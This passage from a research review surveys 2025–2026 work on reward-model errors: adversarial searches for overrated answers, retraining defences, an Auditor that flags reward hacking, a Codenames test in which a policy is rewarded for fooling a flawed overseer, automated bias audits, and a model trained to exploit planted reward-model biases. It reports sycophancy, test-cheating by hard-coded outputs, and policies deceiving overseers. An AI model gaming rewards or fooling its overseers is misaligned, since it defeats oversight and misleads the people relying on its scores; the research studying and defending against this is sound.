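Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two sets of comparisons about harmful requests, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each generated answer was about as harmful as the original. REFORM was better than random edits, or a method that prompts a language model to vary chosen attributes, at finding preferred answers that the reward model scored too low. For answers that people should reject, it did no better overall than those simpler methods and found errors for fewer prompts.

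REFORM was therefore weaker at finding false approvals than at finding good answers with low scores. It found more false approvals with ten or more candidate tokens at each step instead of five, but the text was less readable, and Pathmanathan and Huang did not want to train a reward model on meaningless answers.

The published examples may also reflect bad labels. In one, a misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the dataset's preferred answer, which also explained how to steal data, scored 3.4. In another, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, below both of the dataset's answers, which gave help. Spelling may have affected these scores, but the reward model may also have learned from its training data that helping is better than refusing. A search can find a score that looks wrong without showing whether the error came from the model or from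 the preferences in its training data.

REFORM returns examples of errors but no explanation of them, whereas some searches developed in 2026 return a description of the bias.

### Retraining on the failures

Both groups used the answers they found to repair the reward model. Adv-RM pairs each adversarial answer, labeled as rejected, with an ordinary chatbot answer that the target scores above average, labeled as preferred. No person checks these labels, so they are correct only if the adversarial answer is actually worse. For about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, human raters did not judge it worse. At that rate, about a fifth of the new labels would teach the reward model to prefer an answer that people considered no better than the rejected one, or worse.

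Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data and trained a new 8-billion-parameter reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. The best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training could continue longer without the answers getting worse.

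Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, although it fell by about one point on ordinary chat. Two rounds of attack and retraining brought the total compute to 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the adversarial answers because they are too alike.

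For REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang altered only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margins. Their earlier work had suggested that low-loss pairs have the most influence on what a reward model learns. REFORM generated a new version of each answer in these pairs and kept the versions that reversed the reward model's ranking. Each selected pair can yield two new comparisons, so the training set grew by about 10%.

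Pathmanathan and Huang measured robustness by having a language model make preferred answers longer, or repeat, capitalise or misspell harmful words, and recording how much less often the reward model ranked the preferred answer first. In the 2026 conference version, they report an average improvement of 35% to 45%, although the repaired model did slightly worse when the words were capitalised. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails.

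According to the paper's formula, this test changes only the preferred answers, so it measures whether the reward model still recognises a good answer after the change, not whether it has stopped giving bad answers high scores. The policies trained with the repaired model are better evidence of that, because their answers were equally or slightly less harmful.

Retraining from scratch was important. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the existing reward model on only the new comparisons, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, barely better than chance. Training on a small set of corrections without the original data can therefore erase most of what a reward model has learned.

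### Resistance to a different attack

The attack on the repaired Adv-RM model used the same kind of policy and the same two-case reward and filter as before. Its failure shows that retraining removed the errors this search could find. Other errors might remain, and the search could also have failed because the second reward model shares them.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired reward models against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues ran such tests on versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained with several kinds of adversarial training, but did not include Adv-RM. They started with 100 prompts on which every version of the model scored the good answer above three bad ones.

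Three of the attacks edited the bad answers, keeping the most promising edits at each of up to 512 steps. One made typing errors and deleted, duplicated or swapped words. Another used the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. The third used a separate language model to suggest words that fitted the context. These three attacks succeeded if the edited answer scored above the good one. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeded if that answer's score rose. The table gives success rates in per cent.

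| Training used as a defence | Typing and word errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Four methods combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training against gradient-guided swaps also helped against typing errors but did little against inserted sentences. Paraphrase training, which had helped on *reWordBench*, made almost no difference to these attacks. Even the combined training, which left out paraphrases, hardly changed the success rate of swaps that fit the context, although that attack then needed 83 edits on average instead of 49.

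The success rates are high partly because the attacks could make many edits, and Tamber and colleagues caution against reading them as proof that the defences failed. The researchers also judged success by the scores alone, although an attack that can replace hundreds of words might sometimes improve a bad answer and so deserve a higher score. But if the combined training had produced general robustness, all three editing attacks should have become much harder, and one remained almost as successful as before.

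The combined training still helped. An LLM judge preferred the answers of a policy trained with the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons, versus about 40% to 43% for a policy trained with the ordinary one. A reward model can therefore be more useful for training and still be easy to fool with an attack it has not seen.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

After a reward model is retrained once, a policy may later find errors that the retraining did not cover. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and add a second network that checks its scores throughout policy training.

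The method first trains two networks, the Hacker and the Auditor, against each other. The Hacker is a policy that earns reward for high scores from the reward model and loses reward when the Auditor flags its answers. A KL penalty keeps its language plausible. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer deserves its score.

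To train the Auditor, the researchers need examples of undeserved scores, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. They select the suspicious ones with

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the human-preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the change from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction of the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one, judged by the reward model's activations. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4. Then G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the Hacker's answer may just be very good. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, which suggests that the score rose for a different reason.

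The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward for an ordinary policy:

adjusted reward = r × A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that scores 4 keeps 3.24 points if A is 0.9 but only 0.16 if A is 0.2. The rule works only for positive scores, because an answer that scores −4 would rise to −0.16 if the Auditor flagged it. A developer therefore has to set the zero point of the scale, which human comparisons do not determine.

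Beigi and colleagues compared their method with Adv-RM and a reward model they had retrained on the Hacker's answers. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer. Code gaming is the rate at which it cheated on software tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Code gaming (%) |
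|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 |

Adv-RM reduced both problems, but much of each remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute what remained to biases that both of its reward models had learned from the same data. Flattery and test-cheating can look like normal answers, so the two models may score them similarly. Retraining on the Hacker's answers worked somewhat better, and the Auditor worked best. Retraining and the Auditor both used the same kind of data from the Hacker, so most of the remaining difference between them probably comes from checking each answer during training.

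The Auditor works because the reward model's activations contain information that its score leaves out. On 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model's average scores were nearly identical, at 0.91 for good answers and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4's, based only on the text, were 0.78 and 0.34.

An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit recognised some others. Beigi and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that the Auditor ranks a random good answer above a random exploit. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and excessive length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between code gaming and either of the other two. The Auditor needs access to the reward model's activations, and it may miss exploits that change an answer in the same direction as human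 preferences do. For example, if labellers preferred flattery, the Auditor could treat flattery as a real improvement.

### Rewarding a policy for fooling the overseer

An adversarial policy can also test a whole oversight procedure, including any help the overseer receives. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a test using a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses one of four bad words. The true score is how many of the six good words it guessed before stopping.

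The overseer is another program that estimates the true score, and the researchers gave it deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, and a biased overseer halves their similarity to the clue. An overseer without flaws can calculate the correct reward, so this experiment has an exact reference judgment. Adv-RM had to approximate one with a second reward model.

The policy normally learns from the flawed overseer's reward. In the adversarial runs, it also gets extra reward when the overseer's reward is higher than the reference reward. If the two agree, it gets no extra reward, so the policy has no incentive to play badly when the overseer is right.

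With a flawless overseer judging only the clue, the policy reached a true score of 3.29. With a negligent one, it reached 2.78, but the overseer estimated its score at 4.22. The adversarial incentive lowered the true score by 38%, to 1.73, but lowered the overseer's estimate by only 5%, to 4.00.

The researchers also tried two forms of assistance. In one, the policy lists the good words it is aiming for, and the overseer judges whether the guesser would pick them all. In the other, a second model also criticises the list by claiming that the guesser would choose a particular bad word first. The table gives the true score without and with the adversarial incentive.

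| What the overseer receives | Negligent overseer | Biased overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The clue | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.69 → 1.46 |
| The clue and the target words | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.76 → 2.38 |
| The clue, the target words and criticisms | 2.95 → 2.87 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

Criticism almost eliminated the effect of negligence, because the overseer no longer had to check every bad word itself. Criticism could not correct the bias, because the bias also affected how the overseer judged the criticisms.

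A commenter pointed out that the game makes criticism unusually safe because the best criticism always names the bad word closest to the clue. That word also determines the true score, so a critic cannot mislead the overseer by being too persuasive. In a real debate, a critic might raise a convincing objection to a correct answer. The commenter also suggested a different reward for detecting policies that deliberately underperform, one that favours the lowest reference score that still keeps the overseer's score above a set level. Adv-RM's threshold and heavily weighted second score work in much the same way.

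A simpler search exposed weaknesses that the language model had barely exploited. It sampled eight clues at random, worked out the best target words for each, and selected the option with the highest adversarial reward. Against a negligent overseer who saw the target words, the search's true score fell from 2.16 to 1.09, while the language model's had fallen only from 2.70 to 2.35. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* suggests that the search may have exploited random errors in the guesser's similarity scores. Much of the apparent protection from naming the target words came from the language model's limited ability to find the flaw.

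## Searching for biases that can be stated in words, 2026

The adversarial policies of 2025 produced answers that a reward model overrated, but did not show what those answers had in common. Suppose a developer finds 100 overrated answers that all contain invented quotations. The reward model may favour quotations, named officials, a confident tone or extra length, and each would need a different fix.

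A description such as "prefers invented quotations" is more useful because the developer can test it on new prompts. If it is accurate, the developer can look for the cause of the bias in the training data, watch for the bias in a policy's outputs and write examples to correct it. These examples should be varied, because training on too many of Adv-RM's similar attacks made the resulting policies worse. People can also read the description and decide whether the preference is a fault.

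### Defining a bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, developed a search that returns such descriptions. They call a describable feature of a text an attribute. To test an attribute A, they take answers to many prompts and compare two versions of each, which ideally differ only in whether they have A. This gives two measurements:

- R(A) is the average of r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A), where r is the reward model's score.
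- J(A) is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with A, with a tie counting as half.

An attribute A is a bias if adding it to answers raises the reward model's score on average (R(A) > 0), but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time, counting each tie as half (J(A) < 0.5). Suppose that adding a quotation to three answers changes their scores by +2, +1 and −0.5, so R(A) is about 0.83. If the judge prefers the version without the quotation twice and calls the third pair a tie, J(A) is 0.5/3, or about 17%, and the quotation counts as a bias. The definition needs both measurements because a reward model should score an answer higher when a change improves it.

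### How the search works

The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for medical advice, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. Wang and colleagues checked seven known formatting biases. On a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured only one of the seven, bold text. When users asked for how-to guides, it also favoured lists.

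For each topic, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes a varied set of prompts on the topic. Six open chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. After merging similar proposals, the system keeps 64.
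3. GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to a sample of answers, changing as little else as possible. The original answer serves as the version without the attribute.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
5. The system keeps the 16 attributes with the best combinations of high R and low J.
6. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the system tests them in the same way. After four rounds of variations, it has considered 320 attributes.
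7. The system tests the 10 best on held-out prompts, with rewrites by three different language models. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

In step 2, the researchers reverse the scores, so the language model looks for features of apparently bad answers. They also do not mention reward-model biases, because the language model might then list ones from published papers.

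Step 5 favours attributes that no other candidate beats on both measurements. For example, if four candidates have (R, J) values of (2.0, 0.40), (0.9, 0.22), (0.4, 0.03) and (0.3, 0.30), the search favours the first three because each offers a different trade-off. The fourth is worse than the second on both measurements.

### The audit of Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases, from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of these had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. The table shows five of the 10, with the range of results across the three rewriting models.

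| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The AI's own consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
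| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

The last row includes some clear false approvals. When a user asked how to sneak into a concert, the original answer only refused. The rewritten answer also listed the nervous behaviour and mismatched credentials that give people away, which is part of what the user wanted to know.

Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" was among the seven that failed. It raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge showed no preference for or against it, so it did not meet the definition of a bias.

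### From a typing error to triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces surprised the researchers most. The search found it by varying an attribute that the reward model correctly penalised. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led to the first proposal in this table.

| Round | Attribute | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
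| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

Neither of the first two attributes is a bias, because the reward model and the judge both penalized them. A search that kept only confirmed biases at each round would have dropped this line of search before reaching the spacing. It survived because the judge penalized the attributes heavily, which made it one of the better trade-offs available.

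The preference also varied greatly by topic. Triple spaces raised the average reward by 2.37 on conspiracy theories and 2.31 on questions about the AI's consciousness, but lowered it by 2.20 on Python debugging and 3.68 on workplace emails. The simple average over all 20 topics is about +0.07, so an audit that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

A policy trained against this reward model might never learn to use triple spaces. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the biases they found involve text very unlike what a chatbot normally writes, so training may not produce such text. They still consider these biases worth finding, because it is hard to predict which ones a policy will come across.

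### Invented details

In the made-up events topic, users asked about plausible events that never happened. One user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll online without noting it in print. The chatbot originally answered that it could not provide information about specific articles. The rewritten answer added a quotation, "That's false," from an invented editor-in-chief.

The quotation looked like one case of a broader pattern, so before seeing the final test results, the researchers themselves wrote a more general attribute covering specific invented details that are subtly false but not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, about twice the effect of the quotation alone, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 predicts a 93% chance that a person would prefer the answer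 with the invented details.

The search had therefore found a real bias, but its description was too narrow. A developer who corrected only the preference for unsourced quotations might leave the reward model favouring invented dates, figures and events. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise reading both the descriptions and the answer pairs at the end of an audit.

### What the search can miss

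Wang and colleagues compared three search methods, each limited to 320 attributes. The full procedure used five rounds of testing, with four variations of each surviving attribute, and a shorter version used three rounds with eight variations. The third method, a flat search, wrote all 320 attributes before testing any. The researchers scored each method by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a deduction for any bias that resembled a stronger one. The five-round procedure scored highest and the flat search lowest, but the researchers ran each method only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

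The researchers planted known biases to check what the search overlooks. They used three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. They took two copies of a reward model, added a bonus for the attribute to one and an equal penalty to the other, and used these copies as the reward model and the judge. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a score.

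This experiment tested only the first set of proposals, not the later rounds. The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when noise almost hid its effect on the scores, so it was partly listing noticeable features. Detection depended less on the noise than on how common the attribute was, and it worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share did not. Each setting had only 10 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

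The first proposals can therefore miss any feature absent from the sampled answers, though later rounds can make up for some of this. For example, the search reached triple spaces through its variations, even though they appeared in none of the ordinary answers the researchers checked. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably missed no obvious and widespread bias, but do not think they found every bias. The planted attributes were all easy to see on the page, so the test provides little evidence about subtler biases.

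### Problems with rewrites and judges

The measurements depend on rewrites that change only one thing, and several checks suggest most rewrites came close to this. For 16 of the 17 candidates, more than 90% of the rewrites contained the intended attribute. In another check, one language model compared pairs of answers to identify what the rewriter had added, and another model rated 93% of its guesses as essentially or exactly right.

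The three rewriting models still gave different results. Long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini made the change, but by only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5-mini had presumably changed something else that raised the reward. Four candidates failed the reward-model part of the final test, and all four had their largest effect with GPT-5-mini, the only rewriter used during the search itself. The search had partly selected for quirks of GPT-5-mini's rewrites, much as a policy can overoptimise a proxy reward.

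Even if a rewrite changes only the feature being tested, comparing a reward model's scores for the two versions may not predict whether selection will favour that feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether reward models favour answers that contain the word "AI". In pairs of similar answers with and without the word, four publicly available reward models more often preferred the version without it. Yet when the same models scored candidates for best-of-n selection, they gave higher average scores to the answers containing the word. This can happen if those answers are also better in other ways, in which case best-of-n makes the word more common even though the reward model does not favour it.

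The judge is another weak point, because no human panel checked its verdicts. Wang and colleagues argue that readers can see from the published examples that the rewritten answers are worse. This is true of triple spaces and invented quotations, but less obvious for the advice on mental health. In one example, a user wanted confirmation that Tupac is alive and hiding in Cuba. The original answer was a brief refusal and an offer of other help, and the rewrite added a suggestion to see a professional if the topic was distressing. Some people would find this patronising and others harmless or kind, so the reward model may not be wrong.

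*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, for biases using knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers. The method relies less on a judge's taste and makes errors easier to establish, but it cannot settle questions such as whether advice is patronising.

### Training a model to explain scores

The evolutionary search starts from scratch for each reward model and topic. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. Given a prompt and two answers, the language model writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain why one answer scored higher.

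The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o, which may sound plausible without being correct. It then proposes several explanations for each new pair of answers. To test each explanation, the researchers use a rewriting model to add the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and to remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. The explainer then trains on comparisons between explanations that pass both tests and explanations that do not.

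He and colleagues tested it on 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests. The explainer here is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
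| Explainer trained only on GPT-4o's explanations | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Explainer after learning from the tests | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

The feedback made a small model more accurate than its larger teacher model. But more than half of the small model's explanations failed at least one test, so a developer should check an explanation before acting on it. A low pass rate for the fixed list is understandable, since the list has no correct entry for a preference outside it.

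An explanation can also be correct without revealing a bias. RM-Mistral favoured direct answers and step-by-step instructions, which most users want. To find possible biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral and kept those that seemed unrelated to the quality of the answer. They grouped these into six:

- padding an answer without adding anything
- polished, expert-sounding wording
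- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning extra uses or topics
- more forceful wording
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

An example of the last item adds a claim of roughly 80–90% confidence to the estimate "You can expect around 70% accuracy", though the prompt gives no basis for that level of confidence. Other items are harder to call errors. For example, repeating a user's details may show that the answer fits their situation.

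The researchers then used such descriptions to repair all three reward models. They took existing human comparisons and added a biasing feature to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that the added feature does not make a worse answer better. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary comparison data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models resist answers that exploit their weaknesses.

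| Training | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.2 | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 74.8 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| Comparisons with added biases | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so without the control the repair would have looked more than twice as effective as it was. The descriptions made a larger difference on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary data and to 70.4% with the targeted pairs. On a test of general judging ability, the repaired models stayed within two percentage points of the originals. Repair works much better on some kinds of bias than on others.

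### Shortcuts written as code

Both rewriting models and judges can misread a description in ordinary English. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, avoid some of this ambiguity by having a language model write each proposed pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for whether an answer has more than five list items. A program can then apply the same test to every example in a dataset.

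UNMASK looks for patterns that predict the label and uses an odds ratio to measure how strongly each one does. If answers with a pattern are preferred three times for every rejection, and answers without it are preferred once for every rejection, the odds ratio is 3. A pattern must show a statistically significant link to the label in one part of the data and again in another part that the search did not use.

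Ravuru and Srivastava ran this analysis on the six parts of RewardBench 2, the benchmark on which Skywork-V2-8B ranked first. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label almost perfectly. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting, which marked the rejected answers. Headings were informative in the factual questions, as was a teacherly opening in mathematics. In the part that tests exact instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

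These results describe only the benchmark, because the researchers did not test any reward model on it. A reward model could score well by using the patterns instead of judging the content, but the analysis does not show that any model does. Favoring an apologetic refusal may not even be a shortcut, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

The same paper's experiments on ordinary text classifiers show why the distinction matters. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, UNMASK found 10 predictive patterns. The researchers edited each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. One classifier, BERT, relied on nine of the patterns and another, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern influenced neither classifier despite having an odds ratio of 10. For film reviews labelled as positive or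 negative, the predictive patterns were mostly words of praise or complaint, and none of the 13 that the researchers could test this way was a shortcut.

UNMASK is also limited to finding patterns that code can express. One line of code could detect triple spaces perfectly but couldn't tell whether a quotation is invented. UNMASK found no patterns in the instruction-following part, which may mean that there are no shortcuts there, or only that simple code cannot express them.

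### A model that learned from a list of biases

A readable list of biases can also help a policy exploit them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with 52 biases they had invented. According to their list, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalise answers that advise seeing a doctor.

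The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake articles, memos and research abstracts describing all 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using examples and reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases. They held out the other five and removed training examples in which the model could have used them.

The trained model exploited the five held-out biases much more often than before, although it had not been rewarded for doing so. It also picked up new biases from its prompt. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour code blocks, and asked a question about a different article. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block for no good reason. It did this more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models than to people such as mathematicians or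 academic reviewers.

The model needed both information about the biases and rewards for exploiting some of them before it often exploited the biases it hadn't practised. After reading the documents, but before the training that rewarded exploitation, it used the biases about as often as the original Haiku. When the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, it exploited unpractised biases much less than when it had both.

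Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Training on comparisons between high- and low-reward answers led the model to exploit held-out biases, but training on high-reward answers alone did not. The researchers suspect that imperfect filtering left in some high-reward answers that taught the model to avoid those biases. Llama also made little use of new biases described in its prompt. Haiku's gap between using biases attributed to reward models and using those attributed to others had grown by 11 percentage points over training, but Llama's increase was small and uncertain.

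Because the researchers know all 52 planted biases, the replicated model can also be used to test how many an auditor recovers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the replicated model's next-word predictions with those of the original Llama. Even on unrelated web pages, the trained model gave extra weight to words such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic". These words pointed to at least a third of the biases. However, the word "chocolate" alone does not show whether reward models are supposed to like or dislike chocolate, or in what kind of answer. The method may also find these biases unusually easily, because the training documents stated them outright.

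The experiment gives developers a reason to be careful about publishing audit results. A report on a reward model's real biases may end up in the training data of later policies. If a developer then trains such a policy against the same uncorrected reward model, and it earns rewards for exploiting some of the listed biases, it may begin to exploit the others without discovering them by trial and error. The experiment made this more likely than it would normally be, because it used many documents written for the purpose and trained the model directly on 47 of the 52 biases. Biases also differ between reward models, so a list for one may not help a policy exploit another. Developers can reduce the risk by repairing the reward model before publishing its biases, or by keeping such reports out of the policy's training data.

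## What the errors show about how approval models generalise, 2025–2026

The searches of 2025 and 2026 found many false approvals, but finding one does not explain it. Suppose a reward model overrates an answer with an invented quotation. Its training comparisons may have taught it that quotations accompany good answers. Alternatively, the comparisons may have included nothing like this answer, so training never fixed its score and the number is arbitrary. (A model can also lack a fact that people would use, like the driving agent that could not detect ambulances.)

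The cause of an error affects how well a developer can predict others. A learned surface feature should produce errors wherever it appears, including in untested text, whereas an arbitrary score on one strange answer gives little information about the score on the next.

### Telling the two causes apart

| Test | If the model learned a surface feature | If it had no relevant data |
|---|---|---|
| Count the feature in the training comparisons | People's choices favour it | It is absent or unrelated to their choices |
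| Retrain on the same comparisons with a new random seed | The error returns | The error changes or disappears |
| Add the feature to answers on many topics | Scores usually move the same way | The direction varies |
| Remove the feature from the model's activations | The error shrinks | There may be no single feature to remove |

No single test is decisive. For example, the preference for triple spaces changed direction between topics. This suggests that the score is arbitrary, but a shortcut that the model applies only on some topics would produce the same pattern.

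*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post about a reward model with 7 billion parameters, found that the model scored answers with invented web addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris. A commenter counted addresses in the model's training data. In 940 comparisons, only the rejected answer contained "https://", and in 199 only the preferred answer did. For a model that used only the address, the penalty that best fits those counts would be log(940/199), or about 1.55 points. The data therefore explain the direction of the error. But the commenter pointed out that the post's test answers were artificial, and that the model might treat addresses more sensibly in answers a chatbot would normally write.

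Gibberish is closer to a case with no relevant data. Even there, scores were not simply random, because finding gibberish that scored well took a search. In one attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, sequences scored over 30 at their full 2,048 tokens but only about 7 on average when cut to 1,792. A favoured token that added a little to the score each time it appeared would not produce such a jump.

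### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They didn't need a search because they tested every option, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

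Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The other put "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The second gave them mostly to fragments of computer code, but also placed "homosexuals" near the very bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in training sets, in which case the low score would reflect a surface feature learned from that data.

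The wording of the question changed which distinctions the models made. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models separated positive words more finely than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. A few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions.

The models also tended to overrate common words. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". After the researchers accounted for how positive each word is, the link appeared in two, five and eight models, respectively. Human comparisons are supposed to teach a model which answers are good, so Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference for common words came from the underlying pretrained language model. Which language model a reward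 model was built on also helped to predict which other reward models ranked words similarly, even after accounting for their positions on RewardBench.

Where the preference comparisons do not determine a score, habits from pretraining may determine it instead. Such scores are arbitrary in the sense that they have little to do with human approval, but they are not random, and models with the same pretraining can share them. In the ensembles of 2023, reward models with shared pretraining similarly tended to overrate the same responses.

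### Training a reward model 25 times

The retraining test in the table needs many copies of a model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies on overlapping random subsets of human comparisons. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. With p as the probability that a copy assigns to the person's actual choice, they measured

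memorisation = average p when trained on the comparison − average p when it was held out

If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the model has a rule that covers the case without having seen it. If they are 0.90 and 0.30, the model's general rules give the wrong answer, and it has memorised an exception.

The researchers did this for two datasets and then looked for features that predicted the results. In PRISM, where 21 chatbots wrote the answers, one of the strongest predictors was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, so they must have relied on style. They favoured answers from the chatbots that people usually preferred, and did much worse on held-out comparisons where someone had chosen an answer from a less popular chatbot.

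In the other dataset, Community, the reward models did badly on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. They had not asked about different topics or written worse English than other participants, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a trait of that second sample. Because the less-educated group and the second-round group almost coincide, the data cannot fully separate the effect of recruitment from that of education.

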